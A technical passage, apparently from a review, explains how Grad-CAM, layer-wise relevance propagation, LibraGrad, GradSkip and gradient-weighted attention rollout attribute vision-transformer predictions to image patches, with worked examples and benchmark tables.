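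A ViT that averages its final patch tokens doesn't have this problem. If it normalizes the tokens, averages them and applies a linear classifier, Grad-CAM on the normalized tokens divides the logit exactly among them, as in ResNet-50. But each token may still represent parts of the image outside its own patch.

Moving to an earlier layer makes the gradient non-zero but also makes it differ between patches, so averaging it can distort the patches' scores. Suppose the class token attends to patch 1 with a fixed weight of 0.9 and to patch 2 with 0.1. The patches' tokens contain 1 and 3 units of some feature, and each unit that reaches the class token raises the logit by 1. The patches then contribute 0.9 and 0.3 to the logit. The logit's derivatives with respect to the feature are 0.9 at patch 1 and 0.1 at patch 2. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.5, so it scores the patches 0.5 and 1.5, which reverses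 their order. Multiplying each patch's feature by its own derivative gives the correct contributions.

### Where to take the features and how to combine them

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six places in each block to take the features from. The last column of this table follows from the derivation above and applies to a ViT that classifies from its class token.

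| Features | What serves as a channel | Gradient on patches in block 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the first LayerNorm | Each of the 768 entries | Non-zero |
| Attention weights | Each of the 12 heads | Non-zero in the class token's row |
| Output of each head | Each of the head's 64 entries | Zero |
| Tokens after the second LayerNorm | Each of the 768 entries | Zero |
| Output of the MLP | Each of the 768 entries | Zero |
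| Output of the block | Each of the 768 entries | Zero |

A map from token entries shows which patches contain features that tend to raise the logit, while a map from attention weights shows which patches the class token attended to, with more weight on the heads that matter for the class. If each head has a single averaged weight, the class affects the attention-based map only through 12 weights, one per head.

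The weights can also be either the gradient averaged over the patch tokens, as in a CNN, or the gradient on the class token. The class token's gradient is non-zero even at the output of block 12, so it produces a visible map there. But the classifier never uses the patch tokens from that output, so the map shows only how closely they resemble evidence for the class, not what they contributed.

If the features have several heads, one must also decide whether to remove negative values before or after adding the heads. For a patch that scores 3 in one head and −2 in another, adding first gives 1, while removing negative values first gives 3.

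Six places, two sources of weights and twelve blocks already give 144 versions of Grad-CAM for ViT-Base. Wall and colleagues drew these maps for a photograph of a terrier that the model classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost inverted. Intermediate blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one. The comparison doesn't establish which version is best, because it uses only one photograph and a plausible map isn't necessarily faithful. But an author who doesn't report these choices could have selected the best-looking map from over a hundred.

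### How published papers report the choice

To find out how often authors report them, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers from 2021 onward. They kept those from major computer vision conferences, NeurIPS and the journal IEEE Access. Of about 550 candidates, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT. They sorted these papers by what the authors cited for the method:

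| What the paper cites or explains | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM methods designed for CNNs | 101 |
| A justification or an earlier ViT version that it says it uses | 26 |
| An earlier ViT version, without saying that it uses it | 18 |
| Only the software library pytorch-grad-cam | 17 |
| Nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 |

Only 26 of the papers (15%) therefore explain the adaptation or clearly rely on a paper that does. Even these don't share a standard, because 13 of them each explain a different method. Of the other 13, eight follow the version in ALBEF, a model that connects images with text, and three follow the version of Chefer and colleagues.

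Of the 175 papers, 135 use their heatmaps only as illustrations. Another 23 use them in a working system, for example as a first guess at an object's outline, and 17 use them in a quantitative analysis. In these 40 papers, an undocumented choice can change the results as well as the figures.

The counts probably overstate the problem somewhat. Wall and colleagues define ViTs broadly and include Swin, which needs less adaptation because it ends in an ordinary grid of features. They also count citations, which measure reproducibility imperfectly. A paper that cites only pytorch-grad-cam and uses its standard recipe may be easier to reproduce than one that cites only the original Grad-CAM paper, because the recipe usually applies Grad-CAM to ViTs at the first LayerNorm of the last block. But correcting for these issues is unlikely to reverse the finding that most papers leave the method unclear.

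### Attention Guided CAM

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, use attention from every block and change most of the steps in Grad-CAM. For head $h$ of block $\ell$, their method takes the class token's raw attention scores $s_{\ell h}$, from before the softmax. It passes each score separately through the sigmoid function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each result by the positive part of the logit's gradient $g_{\ell h}$ with respect to the corresponding attention weight, and adds up all heads and blocks:

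$$L^c_j=\sum_{\ell}\sum_h \sigma\big(s_{\ell h,j}\big)\,\max\big(0,\;g^c_{\ell h,j}\big)$$

Each patch keeps its own gradient, which avoids the reversal in the two-patch example. Leem and Seo note that HiResCAM, a 2020 method for CNNs, had already replaced the averaged weights with multiplication at each location.

However, Leem and Seo don't compute the complete gradient. Between blocks, they follow it back along the class token's skip connections and leave out the routes through later attention steps. If block 5 moves information from a dog's ear to a neighbouring patch, and the class token collects it from there in block 9, the method attributes the information to the neighbouring patch. Like DAAM, it records what enters the class token directly but doesn't trace mixed tokens back to their sources.

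Leem and Seo use the sigmoid to suppress isolated bright spots in plain backgrounds, which they attribute to the softmax exaggerating large scores. These are probably the same spots that Darcet and colleagues traced to tokens with unusually large norms. For raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, the softmax gives weights of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, while the sigmoid gives 0.998, 0.881 and 0.731. The other patches are now visible beside the bright spot, but the new values are far from the weights that the network used. The second patch received less than 2% of the head's attention, yet the sigmoid makes it almost as important as the first.

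Leem and Seo argue that the map remains faithful because, when attention varies smoothly, the softmax and the sigmoid respond to a change in the raw score at about the same rate. In this example, the ratio of the two rates is about 10 for the first patch, 0.17 for the second and 0.03 for the third. So the assumption fails when attention has a sharp peak, which is the case the sigmoid was meant to correct.

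The method still did well in their experiments, which used ViT-Base on ImageNet's validation images. For the localization test, they left out images that the model misclassified, kept the parts of each heatmap above half its maximum, and compared boxes drawn around these parts with the annotated boxes. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies in the annotated box, and recall is the share of that box that the method highlights. ABPC is the area between the LeRF and MoRF masking curves, so a higher value suggests a more faithful ranking of pixels.

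| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.089 | 0.477 | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.065 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 0.733 | 0.466 | 0.269 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance method | 0.203 | 0.911 | 0.218 | 0.340 |
| Attention Guided CAM | 0.521 | 0.830 | 0.628 | 0.369 |

Attention Guided CAM has more than twice the IoU of Chefer and colleagues' method. Its precision is lower, so most of this advantage comes from covering more of the object. The better localization is useful for finding objects without box labels. On Pascal VOC photographs with objects of several classes, Attention Guided CAM's IoU was 0.375, against 0.122 for Chefer and colleagues' method. But IoU measures agreement with an annotator rather than with the model, so ABPC is better evidence of faithfulness, and its ABPC is only 8% higher.

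### Why Grad-CAM's scores disagree

Plain Grad-CAM had the lowest IoU of the methods Leem and Seo tested, and its ABPC was well below that of raw attention. It also did poorly in tests by Chefer and colleagues, scoring an mIoU of 40.82 on ImageNet-Segmentation with ViT-Base. But in *Does Explainability Transfer?* by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), it scored 0.93 on the Pointing Game for ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16×16 patches), the highest of the 13 methods tested on that model.

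These results are compatible because both the heatmaps and the tests differ. Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map, and described this as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM. The 2026 benchmark used the tokens after the first LayerNorm of the last block. Wall and colleagues point out that a comparison with "Grad-CAM" on a ViT covers only one particular version of it.

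The Pointing Game is also much less demanding than mIoU. If a dog covers 60 patches and the heatmap has a single bright patch on its nose, the heatmap scores a hit, but its IoU with the dog's outline is 1/60. The benchmark made the task easier still by counting any peak inside the object's bounding box, and the boxes are so large that a random point scored 0.61. Nishankar and colleagues note in their HiLRP paper that on datasets with large, centred objects, even a fixed blob that ignores the image scores at the top of the scale.

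The benchmark therefore includes a stricter test, which measures the share of the heatmap's relevance that falls inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM scored 0.56 on ViT-B/16, the best result of the six gradient and CAM methods in that test, compared with 0.18 for a random map. So this version of Grad-CAM does find objects in a plain ViT, but far less precisely than its Pointing Game score of 0.93 would lead a reader to expect. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, its Pointing Game score fell to 0.55.

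Grad-CAM's maps were also less stable on the ViT than on a CNN. The benchmark measured how much each heatmap changed after small changes to the image, with lower scores being better. Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 and 0.27 on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM++, a variant designed to cover objects more completely, scored 17.18 on the ViT and 0.19 on ResNet-50. Its Pointing Game score fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on the ViT, which is worse than a random point. A few images produced most of the instability. In a second run on 100 images, the median instability score was 2.0, but the worst image scored 523.

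The benchmark attributes the difference in stability to the ratio of higher-order derivatives that Grad-CAM++ uses to weight each location. In a plain ViT, all patches affect the class token through a shared softmax, so terms of opposite sign can bring the ratio's denominator close to zero. Grad-CAM only averages first derivatives and has no such denominator. The results on Swin, which limits attention to small windows, fit this explanation. The two methods were almost equally stable there, at 0.206 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.204 for Grad-CAM.

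## Relevance propagation through linear layers, skip connections and normalization

Grad-CAM divides a logit exactly only in networks that average their final features and apply a linear classifier, and even there it stops at the last layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, carries the division back to the image. It places the score at the output and passes it backward one layer at a time, with a fixed rule for each kind of layer, until every patch or pixel has a share. Let $R_i^{(\ell)}$ be the relevance of activation $i$ in layer $\ell$. Conservation means that for every layer

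$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)}=\sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)}=f_c(x)$$

One can check each layer separately, because a chain of layers that each preserve the total also preserves it from end to end.

### The rule for a linear layer

A linear layer computes $z_j=\sum_i a_iw_{ij}$ from its inputs $a_i$. Input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to output $j$, so the natural rule divides each output's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

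$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

To see that the rule conserves relevance, add up the inputs' shares and swap the order of the two sums:

$$\sum_i R_i=\sum_j R_j\,\frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j}=\sum_j R_j$$

The proof assumes that every $z_j$ is non-zero and that the layer has no bias. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron and its bias contributes 1, so that $z_j=2$. If the neuron's relevance is 2, the inputs receive 3 and −2, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the inputs' relevance therefore sums to the logit only if all biases are zero. Setting them to zero is a useful way to test an implementation.

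Division by $z_j$ is also a problem when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.99 and the neuron's relevance is 1, the inputs get 300 and −299. Three common variants change the fractions:

$$\text{epsilon:}\quad \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\qquad\quad z^+\text{:}\quad \frac{a_iw_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}^+}\qquad\quad \text{gamma:}\quad \frac{a_i(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}(w_{i'j}+\gamma w_{i'j}^+)}$$

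Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero. The $z^+$ rule ignores negative weights. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) lists it among the most often used rules. The gamma rule keeps negative weights but gives positive weights extra influence. It equals the proportional rule at $\gamma=0$. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that the gamma rule approaches the $z^+$ rule as $\gamma$ grows.

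A two-layer network shows the drawback of each rule. Let $x_1=x_2=1$, $h_1=x_1+x_2=2$ and $h_2=x_2=1$, and let the output be $h_1-h_2=1$. The output always equals $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on it.

| Rule | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=0.25$ | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 |
| $z^+$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

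The epsilon rule loses some relevance. The $z^+$ rule conserves the total but gives half of it to the irrelevant input $x_2$, because it discards the path through $h_2$ that cancels the effect of $x_2$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, also notes that some LRP rules can assign relevance to an input with no influence.

People accept these errors because the proportional rule gives noisy maps in deep networks. A large epsilon damps neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, so *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used $\epsilon=0.1$ and got a smoother division of relevance. Nishankar and colleagues use $\gamma=0.25$ in HiLRP, their version of LRP. They report that $\gamma=0$ conserves relevance but gives noisy pixel maps, while larger values give cleaner maps with a bias toward positive evidence. They also acknowledge that localization depends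 on $\gamma$ in all their models, so the theory doesn't fully determine the map. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the need to tune the settings, or mix the rules, for each dataset as the main problem with the modified rules.

The $z^+$ and gamma rules also fit ViTs less well than older CNNs. They favour positive weights, which is the same as favouring positive contributions only if the inputs are never negative. This holds for every layer after the first in a CNN with rectified units, but LayerNorm and GELU both produce negative values in a ViT. For example, an input of −1 with a weight of 3 contributes −3, and the gamma rule with $\gamma=0.25$ enlarges this to −3.75. Chefer and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the relevance only among pairs of input and weight whose product is not negative, though their rule still discards all opposing evidence.

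### Relevance from a single backward pass

LRP doesn't need separate code for every layer, because multiplying each activation by its gradient already applies the proportional rule. Define $R_i=a_i\,\partial f/\partial a_i$. In a linear layer, the chain rule gives

$$R_i=a_i\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}=\sum_j a_iw_{ij}\frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

In gradient times input, the gradient is relevance per unit of activation. A rectified unit multiplies its input by 1 or 0 and passes relevance on unchanged. So in a network of linear layers and rectified units without biases, gradient times input is the same as LRP with the proportional rule throughout. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses this equivalence to find the layers of a transformer where conservation fails.

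One can implement other rules by changing the gradient while leaving the network's output as it was. The main tool is a command that marks a quantity as constant during the backward pass, written here as $[\cdot]_{\text{const}}$. For the gamma rule, let $z'_j$ be the layer's output with the modified weights, and replace $z_j$ by

$$z'_j\left[\frac{z_j}{z'_j}\right]_{\text{const}}$$

This expression has the same value as $z_j$, but its derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)\,z_j/z'_j$. Multiplying this derivative by $a_i$ and by the gradient arriving at output $j$, $R_j/z_j$, gives the gamma rule. For the epsilon rule, the gradient arriving at output $j$ is multiplied by $z_j/(z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j))$.

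GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by the standard normal cumulative probability $\Phi(x)$, needs a similar change. At $x=1$ its output is 0.84 but its derivative is 1.08, so gradient times input multiplies relevance by about 1.29. Treating $\Phi(x)$ as a constant makes the derivative 0.84 and passes the relevance on unchanged.

After these changes, one ordinary backward pass gives the relevance of every activation. Arras and colleagues prove that the approach reproduces LRP and AttnLRP, a later variant for transformers. They describe it as simpler and faster than the existing AttnLRP software, which replaces the backward function of every layer. HiLRP works the same way and also records each stage's total relevance divided by the starting score, so users can see where conservation fails.

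AttnLRP takes little computation compared with RISE, which runs the network on many masked images. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports about 67 billion floating-point operations for an AttnLRP map of ViT-Base and about 141 trillion for a RISE map.

### Choosing the score to explain

The backward pass can start from any number that the network computes, and the heatmap explains whichever number is chosen. LRP normally starts from a logit, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes. Chefer and colleagues instead start from 1 for the chosen class, so their scores are fractions of a total of 1 and don't show how large the logit was.

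A logit includes evidence that the class shares with other classes. Suppose the fur in a photograph contributes 4 to both the "dog" and the "wolf" logit, while a collar contributes 1 to "dog" and −1 to "wolf". The logits are 5 and 3. A map of the "dog" logit gives the fur 4 and the collar 1, although the collar alone explains why the "dog" logit is higher. Starting from the difference between the logits gives the fur 0 and the collar 2.

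Starting from the probability gives nearly the same map with much smaller numbers. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla p_{\text{dog}}=p_{\text{dog}}\,p_{\text{wolf}}\,\big(\nabla f_{\text{dog}}-\nabla f_{\text{wolf}}\big)$$

In the example, $p_{\text{dog}}$ is 0.88, and the factor in front is 0.105. If the logits differed by 10 instead of 2, the factor would be 0.000045. The factor is the same for every patch, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it makes the map of a confident prediction look almost blank next to the map of an uncertain one, and the values can round to zero in low-precision arithmetic.

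Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this, but requires choosing a rival class. Arras and colleagues had a natural choice in their experiments on text, where they explained the difference between the scores for a verb's singular and plural forms. Each ImageNet class has 999 possible rivals. Chefer and colleagues describe two earlier methods for CNNs, Contrastive-LRP and Softmax-Gradient-LRP, that compare the chosen class with all the others. The contrast also removes useful information, since the fur in the example gets no relevance even though the network may need it to recognize an animal at all.

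Models that learn from unlabelled images have no class logits. One could train a classifier on their features, but the heatmap would then depend partly on that classifier. Nishankar and colleagues avoid this by starting from a similarity score. They pass an image $x$ and its mirror image $x'$ through the frozen model $g$ and compute the cosine similarity of the two output vectors:

$$s=\frac{g(x)\cdot g(x')}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x')\rVert}$$

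Relevance then shows which pixels of $x$ make its representation resemble that of the mirrored copy. In a comparison of six ViT-B models with different pretraining, using 30 images, the training objective strongly affected which parts of the image the maps highlighted. The score doesn't refer to any object, so a background that looks the same in both views can legitimately receive much of the relevance.

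The same approach works for CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared vector space. Nishankar and colleagues keep the caption's vector fixed and explain its cosine similarity to the image's vector. For pictures of a koala, a panda and an owl, the matching captions had similarities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.31, while a caption about a car had 0.20, 0.19 and 0.20. The animal also received more positive relevance with the matching caption. These examples illustrate the method but don't test localization, which they say was weak for CLIP. The car caption's similarities suggest that over half of each matching score may have little to do with the animal. Explaining the difference between two captions' similarities would remove the shared part, as it does for logits.

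### Cancellation at skip connections

A skip connection is a simple addition, so the proportional rule applies directly. Suppose one entry of a token is 100, the attention step adds −99, and the sum has relevance 1. The rule gives

$$R_{\text{skip}}=\frac{100}{1}\cdot1=100,\qquad R_{\text{attention}}=\frac{-99}{1}\cdot1=-99$$

The skip path's 100 and the attention path's −99 still add up to 1, so a conservation check doesn't reveal a problem. But both paths lead back to the same patches, and a small error in dividing either number among them can exceed the score being explained. If the 100 splits 60:40 between two patches and the −99 splits 50:50, the patches end up with 10.5 and −9.5. Changing the first split to 59:41 moves 1 unit from one patch to the other, which equals the entire score. ViT-Base has 24 skip connections where this can happen.

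Computing relevance as gradient times input avoids explicitly dividing by a small sum, but it gives the same large values because the two terms the network added are 100 and −99.

Chefer and colleagues found such instabilities in practice and rescale the two branches. If the branches' total relevances are $S_u$ and $S_v$ and the relevance of the sum is $S$, the new totals are

$$\bar S_u=\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,S,\qquad \bar S_v=\frac{|S_v|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,S$$

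In the example, the skip path gets 100/199 ≈ 0.503 and the attention path gets 99/199 ≈ 0.497. The method is more stable because both values are now moderate, and they still sum to 1. But it loses the sign of the attention path's contribution, giving positive relevance to a term that almost cancelled the output.

GradSkip, the method of Buratti and colleagues, instead estimates how much relevance should follow each path. For each block, it multiplies the gradient by the block's output $O^\ell$ and by its input $O^{\ell-1}$, and adds up the absolute values in each case. The attention path's share is

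$$\beta_\ell=\frac{\sum|\nabla O^\ell\odot O^\ell|}{\sum|\nabla O^\ell\odot O^\ell|+\sum|\nabla O^\ell\odot O^{\ell-1}|}$$

The rest of the relevance passes through the skip connection and stays at the same grid position. If a block leaves its tokens unchanged, $O^\ell=O^{\ell-1}$ and the published formula sends half the relevance through attention, the same fixed share that rollout uses, although Buratti and colleagues intend blocks that barely change their tokens to send little. GradSkip then rescales the scores to the right total, so the fact that it conserves relevance is not evidence that it divides relevance correctly between attention and the skip connection.

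GradSkip did well in Buratti and colleagues' tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For ViT-Base, the difference between its insertion and deletion scores was 0.45 when they filled deleted pixels with the mean colour, compared with 0.29 for both Chefer and colleagues' method and AttnLRP. Its Pointing Game score was 0.868, compared with 0.768 for Chefer and colleagues' method and 0.484 for AttnLRP. The comparison with AttnLRP is doubtful, because Nishankar and colleagues measured a Pointing Game score of 0.78 for AttnLRP on the same architecture, though with different images. GradSkip also weights the attention heads by their gradients and by how concentrated their attention is. The ablations vary this weighting but not the skip rule, so the skip rule's contribution is unclear.

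### Why normalization destroys relevance

LayerNorm causes a more serious failure than the skip connection. Consider a function that divides one number by the length of a vector:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}}$$

At (3, 4) its value is 3/5 = 0.6. Its derivatives are $x_2^2/5^3=0.128$ and $-x_1x_2/5^3=-0.096$. Multiplying them by the inputs 3 and 4 gives relevances of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0 instead of 0.6.

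The same happens at every other point except the origin. Doubling both inputs leaves $f$ unchanged, so $f$ is constant along the line from the origin through $(x_1,x_2)$. The sum of the relevances, $x_1\,\partial f/\partial x_1+x_2\,\partial f/\partial x_2$, is the rate of change of $f$ along that line, so it is zero.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it divides, but it has the same insensitivity to scale. Leaving out its learned scale and shift, with input variance $\sigma^2$ and stabilizing constant $\epsilon$, the relation that Ali and colleagues derive simplifies to

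$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\sigma^2}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about one millionth of the relevance remains. ViT-Base applies LayerNorm to the class token just before the classifier, so the scores from plain gradient times input already sum to almost zero at the output of block 12, whatever the logit. Individual positive and negative scores can still be large, so the heatmap isn't blank.

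The usual fix is to treat the denominator as a constant. In the example, $f$ becomes $x_1/5$, whose derivatives are 0.2 and 0. The relevances are then 0.6 and 0, and their sum is correct. For LayerNorm, this means holding the standard deviation constant and propagating relevance through the subtraction of the mean, which is linear. Cosine similarity needs the same treatment when it is the starting score, since doubling $g(x)$ doesn't change it. Nishankar and colleagues therefore hold the product of the two vector lengths constant.

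The repair ignores each input's effect on the denominator. In the example, $x_2$ gets no relevance, yet setting it to zero would raise $f$ from 0.6 to 1. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over the possible sets of other inputs, account for this suppression. The table sets $f(0,0)=0$.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, denominator fixed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
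| Removing one input at a time | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Treating the denominator as a constant corrects the total relevance given by plain gradient times input, but it loses the correct information that $x_2$ lowers the output. In a ViT, a background patch could add a long vector to the class token in a direction that the classifier ignores. The final LayerNorm would then shrink the evidence for every class, but the method with a constant denominator would assign the patch no relevance for this effect.

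The repair is also easy to get wrong in software. Nishankar and colleagues found that timm, a widely used library of vision models, has special versions of normalization layers that aren't repaired when the general layer is. Missing a single layer can reduce the sum of relevance to zero without an error message, so their program stops if any normalization layer runs without the repair.

### LibraGrad

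Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, generalize the repair and test it on many models. They start from a version of conservation that counts biases as inputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_k b_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

Networks of linear layers and rectified units satisfy this equation, with or without skip connections, except at the points where a rectified unit switches. Mehri and colleagues show that multiplication and division violate it. If two functions each satisfy the equation, gradient times input sums to twice the output for their product and to zero for their quotient. For example, $x\cdot x$ at $x=3$ has the value 9, but its gradient times input is 6·3 = 18.

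LibraGrad changes the backward pass in four places. In a product, it either halves the gradient to each factor or holds one factor constant. It halves the gradients in gated MLPs, which multiply two branches together. It holds the attention weights constant so that the gradient passes only through the values, and does the same with the $\Phi(x)$ in GELU and the standard deviation in LayerNorm. The network's predictions don't change, and the extra computation is negligible.

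These are mostly the LRP rules described above, but LibraGrad applies them to the gradient itself, so any gradient-based heatmap method can use the result. LibraGrad performed best with FullGrad+, which sums gradient times input over every layer and includes the biases. Mehri and colleagues compared ordinary and repaired gradients on seven models, six of them large. They ran a deletion test, which removes the most relevant regions first, on 1,000 ImageNet images and a segmentation test on 5,000. Higher scores are better on both tests, and a random map scored 25.4 on deletion and 38.3 on segmentation.

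| Method | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, repaired | Segmentation, ordinary | Segmentation, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 | 48.5 | 65.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

AttnLRP scored 44.9 and 50.4. Repaired gradient times input did about as well, and repaired FullGrad+ did much better. The repair also helped on MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. This supports the claim that attention is not the only cause of poor gradient maps.

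Mehri and colleagues' own results include exceptions to the improvement they call universal. The segmentation score of one Grad-CAM variant fell from 60.3 to 46.7 on DeiT3-H. On a set of medical X-rays, the deletion test score of gradient times input fell from 25.5 to 21.6.

They also removed the repairs selectively from FullGrad+ on EVA2-S, a small ViT with gated MLPs:

| Version | Deletion score |
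|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 |
| No repair of the activation function | 71.6 |
| No bias terms | 71.5 |
| No repair of the gated MLP | 67.0 |
| No repair of attention | 65.2 |
| No repair of attention or LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| No repair of LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| No repairs | 48.0 |

LayerNorm matters most, as the mathematics suggests, but the effects are not additive. Repairing attention without repairing LayerNorm gave a lower score than repairing neither.

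Conservation probably explains only part of the gain. Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the output and the sum of the relevances on 100 images. Averaged over the seven models, the repair reduced this gap from 11.0 to 0.0 for FullGrad. But the scores of FullGrad+, a different method, don't sum to the logit even after the repair, because it adds maps from many layers and each map already accounts for part or all of the logit. Leaving out the biases also breaks exact conservation, yet it lowered the deletion score by only 0.2.

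Integrated Gradients is meant to give the right total without holding anything constant. It averages the gradients at points on a straight line from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. In theory, the result sums exactly to the change in output, but with 50 steps the average gap in the same test was still 6.2. The two-number example shows how this can happen. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 4), $f$ is 0.6 everywhere except at the origin, so the entire change happens there. At every other point the relevances sum to zero, so adding more steps doesn't help.

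## Weighting attention by gradients and relevance

LRP can assign relevance to any number inside a network, including the attention weights. At CVPR 2021, Chefer and colleagues presented a method that uses this to improve attention rollout. It still multiplies the attention matrices together, but first weights each matrix's entries by how much they matter for the chosen class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this method and rollout as the two that have become standard for transformers.

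### Relevance for every attention weight

The method starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and passes it backward with the LRP rules and rescaled skip connections described above. It records the relevance of every attention weight in every head and block, but doesn't use the relevance of the pixels.

To reach the attention weights, relevance must pass through the product $O=AV$, in which a head multiplies its attention weights by the value vectors. In a linear layer, only one of the two factors is an activation, and the other is a fixed weight. Here both are activations, so the proportional rule gives each of them the full relevance and doubles the total, as gradient times input does for any product. Chefer and colleagues prove this for whole matrices:

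$$\sum_{i,j}R(A_{ij})=\sum_{j,d}R(v_{jd})=\sum_{i,d}R(O_{id})$$

The method corrects the total with the same rescaling it uses for skip connections. Since the two factors in a product always have equal relevance totals, the rescaling gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values.

Let $R_{\ell h}$ be the resulting relevance matrix for head $h$ of block $\ell$, and $\nabla A_{\ell h}$ the derivative of the class score with respect to each attention weight. The method multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, sets negative results to zero, averages over the $H$ heads, adds the identity matrix for the skip connection, and multiplies the blocks together:

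$$\bar A_\ell=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A_{\ell h}\odot R_{\ell h}\big)^+,\qquad C=\bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1$$

As in rollout, the class token's row of $C$ gives the heatmap.

Although the formula looks like rollout, it probably behaves differently. In rollout, attention and the skip connection have equal weight. Here the identity matrix has entries of 1, while a block's attention weights share a total relevance of at most 0.5. In ViT-Base, that total is divided among 12·197·197 = 465,708 entries. If $E_\ell$ is the part of $\bar A_\ell$ without the identity, two blocks give

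$$(I+E_2)(I+E_1)=I+E_1+E_2+E_2E_1$$

When the entries of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are small, the last term is much smaller still. It is the only term that tracks information passing from one patch through another to the class token. The heatmap is therefore close to a sum of separate maps, one per block, of the information the class token received directly.

### Dropping LRP

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, describe a simpler method. It starts with $R=I$ and updates $R$ at every block, from the input upward:

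$$\bar A=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\nabla A_h\odot A_h)^+,\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

Since $R+\bar AR=(I+\bar A)R$, this is the same kind of product as before. For a plain ViT, the method differs only in using the attention weights themselves instead of their LRP relevance. It needs only a few lines of code that record attention weights and gradients, whereas the original method's LRP pass needed a custom version of every layer. Chefer and colleagues also give update rules for models in which one sequence attends to another, such as models that combine text with images.

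Multiplying by the gradient also brings back the value vectors that rollout ignores. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output for token $i$, then

$$A_{ij}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{ij}}=g_i\cdot(A_{ij}v_j)$$

The right side is a first-order estimate of how much the content that token $i$ takes from token $j$ adds to the logit.

Suppose a layer has two heads, and the class token attends to a dog patch and a cat patch. We want to explain the "dog" score.

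| | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, head 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attention, head 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gradient, head 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gradient, head 2 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Gradient times attention, head 1 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Gradient times attention, head 2 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Mean attention | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean of the positive products | 0.16 | 0 |
| Mean of all products | 0.16 | −0.13 |

The weighted map highlights only the dog, whereas mean attention can't distinguish the dog from the cat. But the weighted map gives the cat patch the same score as a patch of blank wall, even though the cat patch lowers the "dog" score almost as much as the dog patch raises it. If the network had low confidence in "dog" because of the cat, the map wouldn't show that.

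### What happens to negative evidence

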